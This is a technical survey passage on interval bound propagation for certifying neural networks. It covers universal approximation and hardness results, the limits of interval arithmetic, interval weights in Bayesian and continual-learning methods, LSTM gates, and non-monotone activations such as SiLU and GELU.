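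If each bump had the height of f at that place and the bumps were added up, then over a box covering many bumps, each one would contribute an interval from 0 to its full height, and the upper bound would be the sum of all the heights. Baader, Mirman and Vechev solved this by slicing the function horizontally, and Wang and colleagues kept the idea.

Suppose f ranges from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.3. Wang and colleagues cut this range into slices of height δ/3 = 0.1. Each slice gets a subnetwork that outputs about 1 where f is well above the slice and about 0 where f is well below it. Adding the outputs and multiplying by 0.1 approximates f. Each subnetwork adds the bumps for all grid intervals, of every length, on which f exceeds the top of the slice, then applies one more step to keep the total between 0 and 1. Any box where f is well above the slice therefore fits inside one of these intervals,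 and that interval's bump is enough to prove that the subnetwork's output is close to 1.

Suppose f ranges from 0.42 to 0.58 on a box, and the grid is so fine that f changes by less than 0.1 between neighbouring grid points. The three slices below 0.3 contribute almost exactly 0.1 each, the three between 0.3 and 0.6 contribute anywhere from 0 to 0.1 each, and those above 0.6 contribute almost nothing. The computed interval is therefore at worst about [0.3, 0.6], which is within δ of the true range at both ends. Only the slices near the ends of the range cause errors, however many bumps the box covers.

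With m inputs, each grid box takes 2m + 1 activations, two per input and one for the outer step. The main obstacle is the number of grid boxes. Even if the grid only cuts each pixel's range in half, each pixel has three grid intervals, the two halves and the whole, so a 784-pixel image has 3^784 grid boxes, about 10^374.

### Finding such a network is hard

Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can convert every network with inputs and output in [0, 1] into an efficient network whose interval bounds are accurate to within δ, for any δ below 1/2. With such a method, one interval pass over the whole input box would give the original network's range to within δ. Wang and colleagues proved that finding the range this accurately is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard with any squashable activation. For δ of 1/2 or more, the problem is trivial because the point 1/2 is always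 within δ of both ends of the range.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, a step applied to x + y − 1.5 gives 1 only when both are 1, which is the logical "and". Steep activations can approximate a step. The resulting network has a maximum above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and a maximum of at most 1/2 − δ if none does. Computing the maximum to within δ therefore solves the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A similar encoding works for deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment, which is co-NP-complete.

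This result concerns the worst case. Certified training can still find networks with tight bounds for particular tasks, but it has no general guarantee of success.

### What interval bounds cannot prove

The approximation theorem allows an error δ. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, showed that some of this error is unavoidable. Their example uses the points −2, 0 and 2, labelled −1, +1 and −1. A robust classifier should have the right sign on every box of radius ε < 1 around each point. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but there is no feed-forward ReLU network for which interval propagation proves the right sign on all these boxes. This impossibility result holds for any depth and width, and for convolutional and residual networks too.

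The proof assumes that such a network exists. Its output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that if a network has the same value at both ends of an interval, the computed bounds for some box strictly inside the interval include that value. So there is a box [a, b], with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, whose bounds include 0. Some box centered at 0 with radius below 1 contains [a, b], so its bounds also include 0, which contradicts the assumption.

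A tanh network shows how close one can get:

f(x) = tanh(μ(x + 1)) − tanh(μ(x − 1)) − tanh(2μ).

For every μ > 0, f is 0 at −1 and 1, positive between them and negative outside, so it classifies all the boxes correctly. On [−ε, ε], interval propagation gives the lower bound 2 tanh(μ(1 − ε)) − tanh(2μ). This bound is positive up to a radius ε of 0.47 for μ = 1, 0.89 for μ = 5 and 0.989 for μ = 50. Steeper steps bring the provable radius closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

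A second theorem covers ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or +1 at each point. For any α above 0 and up to 1, interval propagation cannot prove the right sign within distance α of every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points. With α = 0.5, it fails for nine or more points, however many neurons the layer has. This is because an active ReLU keeps its slope for all larger inputs (or all smaller ones, if its weight is negative), so the network needs new neurons to cancel the old slopes each time its graph changes direction. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of these slopes instead, so the bounds get wider as the number of turns increases.

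Mirman and colleagues write that their theorems extend trivially to any monotone bounded activation. For the three-point theorem this is correct for tanh and sigmoid. Both are continuous and strictly increasing, and the parts of the proof that involve the activation only need to invert it. (Continuity is essential: a network with jumps at −1 and 1 could prove every box.)

For the theorem about one hidden layer, the remark is wrong. Eight tanh neurons in one hidden layer are enough for the nine points:

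f(x) = −1 + Σ (−1)^(j+1) (1 + tanh(10(x − 2j − 1))), with j running from 1 to 8.

Each neuron switches the output's sign halfway between two neighbouring points. On a box of radius 0.5 around any of the points, all eight neurons are saturated, and the computed interval stays within 0.0002 of the correct label. Tiny changes to the weights make the outputs at the points exactly −1 and +1. The same design works for any number of points and any α below 1 if the steps are steep enough. A tanh neuron flattens after its step, so its slope doesn't accumulate.

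Tighter methods also cannot give exact bounds for some functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which continuous piecewise linear functions can be written as a ReLU network with exact bounds on every box. Interval bounds can be exact for all such functions of one variable that are monotone, but not for |x|. DeepPoly's linear bounds can be exact for all convex ones, including |x|. For two variables, no method that encloses each ReLU separately can give exact bounds for any network that computes even max(x, y). For example, if max(x, y) is written as y + ReLU(x − y) and both inputs lie in [0, 1], interval propagation gives [0, 2], twice as wide as the true range.

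### Why the results do not conflict

The approximation theorem guarantees an error within a δ chosen in advance. The three-point theorem requires proofs on boxes that come arbitrarily close to −1 and 1, where the output approaches 0, so no fixed δ is small enough for all of them. If the radius is fixed at 0.99, however, 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on the middle box and at most −0.01 on the outer two, so interval propagation can prove all three labels for a network that approximates this function with δ = 0.005. A radius of 0.999 needs a smaller δ and a different network.

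Wang and colleagues state explicitly that if a robust classifier stays a positive distance from its decision threshold on all the boxes, then some network gives the same labels and interval propagation can prove that network's robustness. The theorem about one hidden layer does fix the radius, but it restricts the depth, whereas the ReLU networks in the approximation theorem have several hidden layers.

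The three-point theorem of Mirman and colleagues excludes only proofs that reach all the way to the decision boundary, which benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 at 8/255 do not require. Their results are therefore not a convincing explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy in deep networks at a fixed radius, although they present them as one. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had earlier suggested that the gap arises because the networks are too small or because training fails to find the right weights. Both explanations are plausible given the enormous size of the known constructions and the hardness result.

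### Exact verification

A complete verifier must decide every case, including those without any margin. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, if there are counterexamples, at least one can be written in fractions short enough for a computer to check with exact arithmetic. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) classifies as co-NP-complete.

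This check does not work with tanh or sigmoid. Their values at nonzero rational inputs are irrational, so a computer can only approximate them, and approximations cannot confirm a tie, where two values are exactly equal. For example, σ(x) + σ(−x) never exceeds 1 on [−1, 1], because it always equals 1. Calculating more digits only gives 1.000…, and splitting the interval brings the upper bound closer to 1 without reaching it. Simple algebra settles this case, but nobody has proved that a general method exists for all such ties.

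Isac and colleagues proved the equivalence with Tarski's problem for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. NLReLU is 0 for negative inputs and ln(1 + x) for positive ones. Logarithms make the problem much more expressive because ln a + ln b = ln(ab), so constraints that only add numbers can describe products. As stated, the theorem does not show that verification is equally hard for networks that use only tanh. *Verisig* proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

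ReLU has this advantage only if the number of layers or steps is limited. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied ReLU networks that feed their output back in as the next input, as happens when a network controls a machine. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether such a network ever reaches a given region, even with four neurons per layer.

### Verification with a margin

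Adding a margin δ removes the ties. Let A be the set of forbidden outputs. The verifier must return "yes" if some permitted input gives an output within δ of A, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from A. Otherwise, either result is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks that have at most six neurons per layer and use tanh, sigmoid or most other common activations.

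The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed input by calculating its output approximately. For example, with δ = 0.04, it is enough to calculate the output to within 0.01. If the true output is within 0.04 of A, the calculated one is within 0.05. If every true output is more than 0.08 away, every calculated one is more than 0.07 away. A threshold of 0.06 therefore separates the two cases. The number of digits the calculation needs depends on how steep the activation is.

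Verification is already NP-hard for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer. Bournez and colleagues extend this hardness to tanh networks by approximating such a ReLU network with six tanh neurons per layer. Four of the six can pass values along almost unchanged because tanh is nearly linear near zero. For x in [−1, 1], tanh(0.01x)/0.01 differs from x by less than 0.00004. The other two neurons approximate the ReLU.

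Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that already allowed a margin for tanh and sigmoid. It shows that finding a network's largest output to within a tolerance is NP-complete for activations of limited steepness. The 2026 theorem extends this hardness to narrow networks, down to a width of six.

A margin makes the tie example easy. Cutting [−1, 1] into 500 equal pieces and running interval propagation on each is enough to prove that σ(x) + σ(−x) never exceeds 1.001 on that interval. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

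### Which activations each result covers

| Result | ReLU | Tanh and sigmoid | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds can come within any δ of the true range | yes | yes | not in the published list |
| Intervals cannot prove all boxes around the three points | yes | yes | not covered |
| One hidden layer can handle only a limited number of points | yes | no | not covered |
| Exact verification | NP-complete | as hard as Tarski's problem if mixed with ReLU and NLReLU | not covered |
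| Verification with a margin, width 6 | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last result requires a continuous, non-polynomial activation with a non-zero slope somewhere. A computer must also be able to efficiently calculate the activation's values and an upper bound on its steepness. Softplus, ELU, arctan and Swish (a close relative of GELU) qualify.

Applying the formula t(1 − t(−x)) to GELU gives a function that rises to about 1.03 and then falls back to 0.84. Because this function is not monotone, the formula does not show that GELU is squashable. But Wang and colleagues note that their proof of the approximation theorem does not need monotonicity. The theorem probably extends to GELU if the program uses the activation's true range on each interval instead of the endpoint rule.

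The three-point theorem depends on the activation being monotonic. With the absolute value as the activation, a single neuron can compute 1 − |x|, and its interval bounds prove the correct sign on all the boxes.

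## Products of two intervals in uncertain weights and gated networks, 2019 to 2026

The bounds so far treat every weight as a known number, so each term of a weighted sum has only one uncertain factor. When a weight is known only to lie within an interval, its sign may be unknown too, and each term becomes a product of two intervals.

Interval weights have several uses:

- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. A box of weights covers many of the networks that this distribution can produce.
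- In continual learning, a network learns several tasks one after another. A box of weights can limit how far later training may go without spoiling an earlier task.
- A developer can use a similar box to settle in advance which updates to a released model are safe.
- Quantisation rounds weights to a coarse grid to save memory. One box can cover every possible way of rounding.

Gated networks need the same arithmetic even when their weights are fixed, because they multiply one activation by another.

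An already quantised network has fixed weights, so the sign split is enough for it. Interval weights help before the rounding, when one proof has to cover every possible result. With 256 levels spread evenly over [−1, 1], rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most 1/255, or about 0.004. In a neuron with 400 tanh inputs, these errors could add up to as much as 1.57, although errors of mixed sign would normally cancel most of that. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 paper by Dang and colleagues that applies interval weights to quantisation.

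### The four-corner rule

Let a weight w lie in [a, b] and an activation z in [l, u]. Then

min(al, au, bl, bu) ≤ wz ≤ max(al, au, bl, bu).

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to every weight of a network. If a weight w lies in [a, b] and the value z it multiplies lies in [l, u], then wz lies between the smallest and largest of the four corner products al, au, bl and bu. For fixed z, wz is linear in w, so it lies between az and bz. Similarly, az lies between al and au, and bz lies between bl and bu, which gives the bound. All four corner products are possible values of wz, so no narrower interval is sound.

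The lower bound on a neuron's weighted sum is the sum of the lower bounds of the products and the bias, and the upper bound is the sum of their upper bounds. Applying the endpoint rule to this interval bounds the neuron's output. The induction over layers works as before, but now covers every pairing of an input in the input box with a network in the weight box. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at many positions, and recurrent networks reuse theirs at every time step. Interval arithmetic treats each use as a separate weight, which keeps the bounds sound but loosens them.

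Leaving out a corner can make the bounds unsound. In the supplementary proof by Wicker and colleagues, the formula for the lower bound includes only three corners and omits bu, although the main text has all four. For example, if w is in [−2, −1] and z is in [−0.9, −0.5], the corner products are 1.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the smallest is bu = 0.5. The three-corner formula gives 0.9, which is too high. With ReLU or sigmoid activations, the omission would not change the lower bound, because u is never negative and so bu is at least au.

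### What non-negative activations save

If z cannot be negative, multiplying a ≤ w ≤ b by z preserves the order:

az ≤ wz ≤ bz.

The upper weight bound then always gives the upper bound on the product, and the lower weight bound always gives the lower one. Only the choice between l and u remains, and it depends on the sign of a or b, as in the sign split. For a layer with weights in [A, B], biases in [c, d] and inputs in [l, u], where l ≥ 0, the pre-activation lies between

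A⁺l + A⁻u + c and B⁺u + B⁻l + d.

Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024), in *HINT*, derive these formulas for a continual-learning method and state that neither the inputs nor the activations may be negative. ReLU and sigmoid satisfy this condition, as does pixel brightness between 0 and 1. But many programs first shift the pixels to have mean zero, and then the formulas can fail as early as the first layer.

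Tanh violates the condition in every later layer. For a weight in [0.5, 1.5] and a tanh output in [−0.762, 0.762], the true range of the product is [−1.142, 1.142]. The formulas above multiply the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together, which gives [−0.381, 1.142]. This interval is unsound because it excludes −1.142, the product of the weight 1.5 and the activation −0.762.

The table gives the exact product interval for each combination of signs.

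| | Activation never negative (l ≥ 0) | Activation of either sign (l < 0 < u) | Activation never positive (u ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight never negative (a ≥ 0) | [al, bu] | [bl, bu] | [bl, au] |
| Weight of either sign (a < 0 < b) | [au, bu] | [min(au, bl), max(al, bu)] | [bl, al] |
| Weight never positive (b ≤ 0) | [au, bl] | [au, al] | [bu, al] |

ReLU and sigmoid networks need only the first column, where a always gives the lower bound and b the upper bound. In the last column, a and b swap places. Tanh can produce all nine cases, including the central one, where a program must compare two candidates for each bound.

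Adding 1 to tanh makes it non-negative, so one could rewrite wz as w(1 + z) − w. With fixed weights this would not change the bounds, because the bias can absorb the constant −w. An interval weight, however, now appears twice, which brings back the dependency problem. In the example, w(1 + z) lies in [0.119, 2.642], and subtracting w gives [−1.381, 2.142], which is sound but 54% wider than the true range. Using the identity that turns tanh into a sigmoid can therefore loosen the bounds when weights are uncertain.

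### Rump's matrix product

Graphics processors are fastest at ordinary matrix multiplication, which has no step for comparing corners. An algorithm that Rump published in 1999 avoids the comparison by using the midpoint-radius form for both factors. Write w = w_c + δ with |δ| ≤ w_r, and z = z_c + ε with |ε| ≤ z_r. Then

wz = w_c z_c + w_c ε + δ z_c + δε.

The first term is the centre of the result. The other three are at most |w_c| z_r, w_r |z_c| and w_r z_r in size, whatever the signs. For a whole layer this gives

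centre = W_c z_c, radius = |W_c| z_r + W_r |z_c| + W_r z_r,

before adding the centre and radius of the bias. With W_r = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula for fixed weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues put the cost at four times that of an ordinary product. Grouping the last two terms as W_r(|z_c| + z_r) saves one of the four multiplications.

The result can be too wide, because the three error terms cannot always reach their worst values together. Take a weight in [0.5, 1.5] and a tanh output in [0, 0.964]. The exact product interval is [0, 1.446]. The centres are 1 and 0.482 and the radii 0.5 and 0.482, so Rump's formula gives a centre of 0.482 and a radius of

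0.482 + 0.241 + 0.241 = 0.964.

The interval is [−0.482, 1.446]. Its upper end is exact, but the lower end is negative although neither factor can be.

For two non-negative intervals, the true lower bound is (w_c − w_r)(z_c − z_r), which contains +w_r z_r where Rump's formula has −w_r z_r. Working through the other sign cases shows that the excess width of a single product is always

2 min(|w_c| z_r, w_r |z_c|, w_r z_r).

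Rump's interval has a width of twice the sum of the same three terms. The excess is therefore at most a third of that width, so Rump's interval is at most 1.5 times as wide as the exact one. The worst case occurs when both intervals have an end at zero. For [0, 2] times [0, 2], the exact result is [0, 4] and Rump's is [−2, 4]. A neuron's whole weighted sum also widens by at most a factor of 1.5, but the widening can compound from layer to layer.

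If either factor has its centre at zero, the excess is zero. Rump's formula therefore gives the exact [−1.142, 1.142] in the example where the sign shortcut failed. It is a sensible default for tanh because it needs no case distinctions and is sound for every combination of signs. For ReLU and sigmoid, the formulas with A and B are better because they also take four matrix products but add no excess.

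### How likely a Bayesian network is to be safe

Wicker and colleagues used interval weights to bound a probability. Suppose someone draws a network at random from a Bayesian network's distribution. How likely is it to give a safe output for every input in a given box? The method finds a lower bound in three steps:

1. Draw a weight vector at random and build a box around it, with a margin for each weight proportional to its variance.
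2. Propagate the input box and the weight box together. If the output box lies inside the safe set, every network in the weight box is safe.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and add up the probabilities of the safe boxes, counting overlaps only once.

Every weight vector outside the safe boxes counts as unsafe, so the sum can never be too high. In the third step, a program must not replace two overlapping boxes with the smallest box around both, because that box can contain weights that the second step never checked.

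The experiments use a Gaussian distribution with independent weights, so the probability of a box is the product of one probability per weight. In a network with a million weights, a single box must therefore extend about 5.3 standard deviations on either side of each weight's mean to hold 90% of the probability.

One test used a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. It had four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine possible advisories. Two properties required that an advisory to climb or to descend stay the best one throughout a region of inputs. Interval propagation proved that these properties held with probabilities of at least 0.974 and 0.970. Two other properties required that an advisory never be the best one in a region, and each held with a probability of at least 0.9999.

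Wicker and colleagues also extended linear bounds to interval weights. Since w − a and z − l are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

wz ≥ az + lw − al.

In the same way, (b − w)(z − l) ≥ 0 gives the upper bound wz ≤ bz + lw − bl. Both bounds hold for every combination of signs. Using them raised the first two probabilities to 0.980 and 0.987 but took about five times as long.

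On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons had a proven safety above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images, but this allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001, a hundredth of the smaller radius usually used for MNIST. With one hidden layer, the radius was 0.025. Interval weights evidently make larger input changes much harder to verify.

### Gates in an LSTM

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence one element at a time. It carries a cell state c and an output h from each step to the next. In its standard form,

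c_new = f · c_old + i · g, h = o · tanh(c_new),

where all products are entry by entry. The gates f, i and o are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1, and the candidate g is a tanh output between −1 and 1. The network computes all four from weighted sums with fixed weights, so the usual rules bound them. For the products, Jia and colleagues apply the four-corner rule.

In this example, f is in [0.6, 0.9], i in [0.2, 0.7], o in [0.3, 0.8], the old state in [−0.5, 1] and g in [−0.8, 0.4]. The last column shows the result if a program multiplies the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together.

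| Quantity | Four-corner rule | Lower × lower, upper × upper |
|---|---|---|
| f · c_old | [−0.45, 0.90] | [−0.30, 0.90] |
| i · g | [−0.56, 0.28] | [−0.16, 0.28] |
| c_new | [−1.01, 1.18] | [−0.46, 1.18] |
| tanh(c_new) | [−0.766, 0.827] | [−0.430, 0.827] |
| h | [−0.613, 0.662] | [−0.129, 0.662] |

The wrong lower bound on h is off by almost a factor of five after one step, and the next step would use that bound as input.

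A gate is never negative, so when it takes the role of the weight, only the top row of the sign table applies. The lower bound uses the gate's upper end if the other factor's lower end is negative, and the gate's lower end otherwise. The upper bound uses the gate's lower end if the other factor's upper end is negative, and the gate's upper end otherwise. Each bound then needs only one multiplication. This shortcut works whenever one factor is non-negative, as the sigmoid gate is in an LSTM. Calculating all four corners, as Jia and colleagues do, is sound whatever the factors' signs.

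Attention, which many language models use to combine information from different words, also multiplies activations. It scores each word by a sum of products and turns the scores into positive weights with the softmax function, exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). The weight for word k is largest when z_k is at its upper bound and all other scores are at their lower bounds, so evaluating softmax at those scores gives a sound upper bound. The weights always sum to 1, but separate intervals for each weight also allow combinations that do not, which is another case of the dependency problem.

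Jia and colleagues tested whether replacing words in a film review with similar ones could change a classifier's answer. Each word had up to eight substitutes, which gave the median review about 10^31 variants. The input box for a word was the smallest box containing the vectors for the word and its substitutes. For each model, the table shows the share of 1,000 reviews that the model provably classified correctly in every variant, and the share for which a strong search found no misclassified variant.

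| Model and training | Certified | Withstood the search |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, standard training | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| LSTM, trained on random variants | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| LSTM, trained on interval bounds | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Convolutional network, trained on interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the LSTM trained on interval bounds, the two percentages are so close that loose bounds can explain at most 1.7 points of what it failed to certify. The LSTM was still 11 points behind the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues suspect that the cause is the long chain of calculations in a recurrent network, along which bounds can become looser. That may explain why this LSTM was harder to train, but it explains little of the gap in the final certificates.

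A small experiment shows that interval bounds can stay tight enough through such a chain to certify a network. An LSTM had to report whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace all the words in between with anything. The sequences had 3 to 10 words. The trained network had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test sequences, though only after 50 epochs of ordinary training before the interval loss was introduced. This is encouraging, but film reviews can be hundreds of words long, and the experiment didn't test sequences of that length.

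### InterContiNet

Training a network on a new task usually makes it worse at the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, limit forgetting by keeping the weights inside a box. Their method, InterContiNet, trains on the first task and finds a box in which every weight vector still does well on it. Training on the second task must stay inside this box and ends with a smaller box within it, and each later task repeats this step. Any later network lies in all the earlier boxes, so the guarantees for earlier tasks still hold.

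Training on each task has two phases. The first trains the centre of the box with the ordinary loss. The second gives each weight the largest radius that fits in the previous box, then shrinks the radii to lower the worst-case loss. This phase stops when the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the ordinary accuracy. For example, if a network gets 95.3% on the first task and the fraction is 95%, its accuracy on that task cannot fall below about 90.5%. To keep each box inside the last one, the method sets the new centre to the old centre plus tanh(μ) times the old radius, and training adjusts μ. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the new centre always stays in the old box.

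The paper's illustration of an interval neuron gives its output as the interval from the lower weight times x to the upper weight times x, which is correct only if x is not negative. For x = −1 and a weight in [0.5, 1.5], it gives [−0.5, −1.5], with the ends reversed. The text states the four-corner rule correctly, and the MNIST networks used ReLU and unnormalised pixels, so the slip would not have mattered there. The theorem about forgetting also has an inequality printed the wrong way round. The worst loss over a smaller box is at most, not at least, the worst loss over a larger box that contains it.

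The main experiments split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks with two classes each. In the easiest setting, the network is given the task each image comes from. In the second, it is not given the task, but every task uses the same two labels. In the hardest, it must choose among all ten classes. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. Neither EWC, which discourages changes to important weights, nor LwF, which trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs, gives a guarantee.

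| Data and setting | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF | Training on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 98.93% | 97.01% | 97.03% | 99.74% |
| MNIST, two shared labels | 77.77% | 76.90% | 82.76% | 99.03% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 40.73% | 18.90% | 49.37% | 98.49% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 72.64% | 67.33% | 93.03% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, two shared labels | 69.48% | 70.26% | 76.97% | 90.54% |
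| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 19.07% | 11.83% | 13.89% | 82.72% |

InterContiNet roughly matches or beats EWC, but the usefulness of its guarantee varies widely. It guaranteed 80 or 90% of the original accuracy on MNIST, but only 10% on CIFAR-10. The guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore at most 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes and well below the 50% expected from guessing between two. The method still limits forgetting on CIFAR-10 in practice, but it doesn't prove a useful bound on it.

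Even on MNIST, the guarantee covers only the training images, as Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge. Because the shrinking phase stops based on a running average over recent batches, a strict guarantee would need one more pass over all the training images with the finished box. The method is also incompatible with batch normalisation, which most modern convolutional networks use, because nobody can bound the normalisation statistics in advance.

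### HINT and soft constraints

InterContiNet needs a radius for every weight, and a large network has millions of weights. HINT, by Krukowski and colleagues, instead uses a hypernetwork, a second network that generates the weights of the first. Each task has a small box of inputs to the hypernetwork, and interval propagation turns this box into a box of weights. The hypernetwork's own weights are fixed numbers at this stage, so the earlier midpoint-radius formula applies, even to negative inputs.

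Training on the next task changes the hypernetwork, so an old input box may then produce a different weight box. HINT discourages this with a penalty that compares the hypernetwork's old and new outputs at the centre and at the lower and upper ends of each old input box. The penalty can keep the change small but does not rule it out, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the method "not strictly sound" and leave it out of their comparison. The criticism is fair, and Krukowski and colleagues themselves write that their guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective.

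HINT has a second problem with convolutional networks. To allow batch normalisation, it runs the network only twice, once with all weights at their lower bounds and once with all at their upper bounds, and treats the two outputs as the ends of the range. Suppose

y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x)

with x = 1 and both weights in [0, 1]. Both runs give 0, but the true range is [−1, 1]. Krukowski and colleagues prove that this shortcut gives an interval inside the one from full interval propagation, but that does not make it sound.

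HINT has much higher ordinary accuracy than InterContiNet. When the network was given the task, HINT reached 90.91% on CIFAR-10 and 79.23% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, compared with 72.64% and 42.0% for InterContiNet. Part of the gain may come from batch normalisation, which InterContiNet could not use. In the setting closest to InterContiNet's guarantee, where a single set of weights serves all tasks, HINT reached only about 15% on CIFAR-100.

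### Provably safe model updates

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues return to hard constraints, looking for the largest box around a trained network's weights in which every weight vector meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the original task. Updates may then use any data and training algorithm. After each step, the method moves every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint.

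The search for the box maximises

size of the box + λ (δ − worst-case error),

where δ is the largest permitted error and the multiplier λ grows when the box violates the limit. Rump's algorithm supplies the worst-case error. In the printed update steps, both signs are the wrong way round for this problem, so a program that followed them literally would move in the wrong direction. That could make the box useless but not the guarantee false, because a separate calculation certifies the finished box.

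Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for looking for some valid box instead of the largest one, which leaves less room for learning. They also object that it starts with a large and possibly unsafe box, and that shrinking this box can make the intervals collapse. As evidence of numerical instability, they point to the learning rates for the radii in the 2022 experiments, which range from 1,000 in one MNIST setting to 10^−20 in one CIFAR-10 setting. They attribute this to interval bounds that become extremely loose even in medium-sized networks. The evidence from the learning rates is hard to dismiss, but the criticism about size is the weakest, since InterContiNet also starts from the largest radii that fit.

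The other main criticism is that InterContiNet makes no allowance for having seen only a finite number of examples. A box that preserves the answers on 100 images may not preserve the accuracy on new ones. For N independent examples and a failure probability β, Hoeffding's inequality lowers the guaranteed accuracy by

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

At 99% confidence, this is 15.2 percentage points for 100 examples, 4.8 for 1,000 and 1.5 for 10,000. The examples must not have been used to choose the box, so InterContiNet's training images would not qualify.

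On MNIST, again in five tasks, the new method was competitive with the usual methods in the ten-class setting and also gave a guarantee. For two tasks, it took 43 seconds in total, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for training without protection. Finding the box took 13 seconds instead of 52. On CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a larger convolutional network, ResNet-18, on the first task and then updated only its final part. With two shared labels, the new method was consistently more accurate than the other methods, although its guaranteed minimum accuracy was below what those methods achieved in practice.

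The largest box was not the most useful, because as the search went on, the box kept growing in directions that hardly affected the output, while the weights that the next task needed had almost no room to change. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them when it updates the weights. It can also use a few examples from the next task to find the weights that task needs, and freeze most of the others. In the ten-class MNIST setting, this raised accuracy on the second task from 20% to 73% when 82.5% of the weights were frozen. Without such examples, the best result was 39%. These are averages over runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points. The guarantee for the first task does not depend on how well the method predicts the next one.

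Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from the text embeddings of five existing language models. They certified a box for this layer and then updated the layer on five other datasets. In these tests, the box guaranteed a non-trivial accuracy on the original data, and the updated layer sometimes performed no worse on the new data than one updated without such limits. In a similar test, they updated a classifier of English reviews for other languages.

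These guarantees cover only the linear layer, since the language models never change. This is also the easiest case for interval weights, because each text has a fixed representation, so z_r is 0 and Rump's formula gives the exact range of every output score. The certified accuracy can still be too low, because the worst weights are chosen separately for each text. Suppose there are two texts, one classified correctly for every w above −0.5 and the other for every w below 0.5. If w ranges over [−1, 1], either text can be misclassified, so the certified accuracy is 0%. But no single w misclassifies both, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

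In deeper networks, an interval on an early weight passes through all the later layers, so it widens the output far more than an interval on a late weight. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the search may then leave the early layers almost no room to change, so updates can adjust only the last few layers.

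## Activations and derivatives that are not monotone, 2021 to 2026

Interval weights affect only a layer's weighted sums. The layer then applies its activation function, which must be monotone for the endpoint rule to apply. Many modern networks use GELU or SiLU, which are not monotone. Tanh and sigmoid are monotone, but their derivatives are not, which matters when a proof concerns a network's derivatives as well as its outputs.

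### How the endpoint rule fails

SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies its input by the sigmoid:

s(x) = xσ(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)).

SiLU is just below 0 for very negative x. As x increases, it falls to about −0.278 near x = −1.28 and then rises without limit. GELU has the same shape with a shallower dip.

| Input interval [l, u] | s(l) and s(u) | True range of SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | −0.269 and 1.762 | [−0.269, 1.762] |
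| [−4, −2] | −0.072 and −0.238 | [−0.238, −0.072] |
| [−4, 0] | −0.072 and 0 | [−0.278, 0] |

SiLU increases on [−1, 2], so the endpoint rule works. It decreases on [−4, −2], so the rule returns the bounds in reverse order, which a program can detect and correct by sorting them. Sorting doesn't help on [−4, 0], where the bounds are already in order but the interval [−0.072, 0] leaves out about three quarters of the true range. For GELU on the same interval, the rule leaves out nearly all of the range, giving [−0.00013, 0] although the function falls to −0.170. Tests with only positive inputs would miss this mistake because both functions increase there.

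### The turning-point rule

For a function that is not monotone, the smallest and largest of its values at the interval's two ends and at every turning point inside give sound bounds. A turning point is where the function switches between falling and rising. Between neighbouring points in this set the function is monotone, so its values there lie between its values at those two points. The bounds are also exact, because the function attains both.

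Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, states this rule for functions that fall to their lowest value, rise to their highest and then fall again, where either falling part may be missing. ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU and SiLU all have this shape, and so do their derivatives. Sine has infinitely many turning points, so a program must list every turning point inside the interval.

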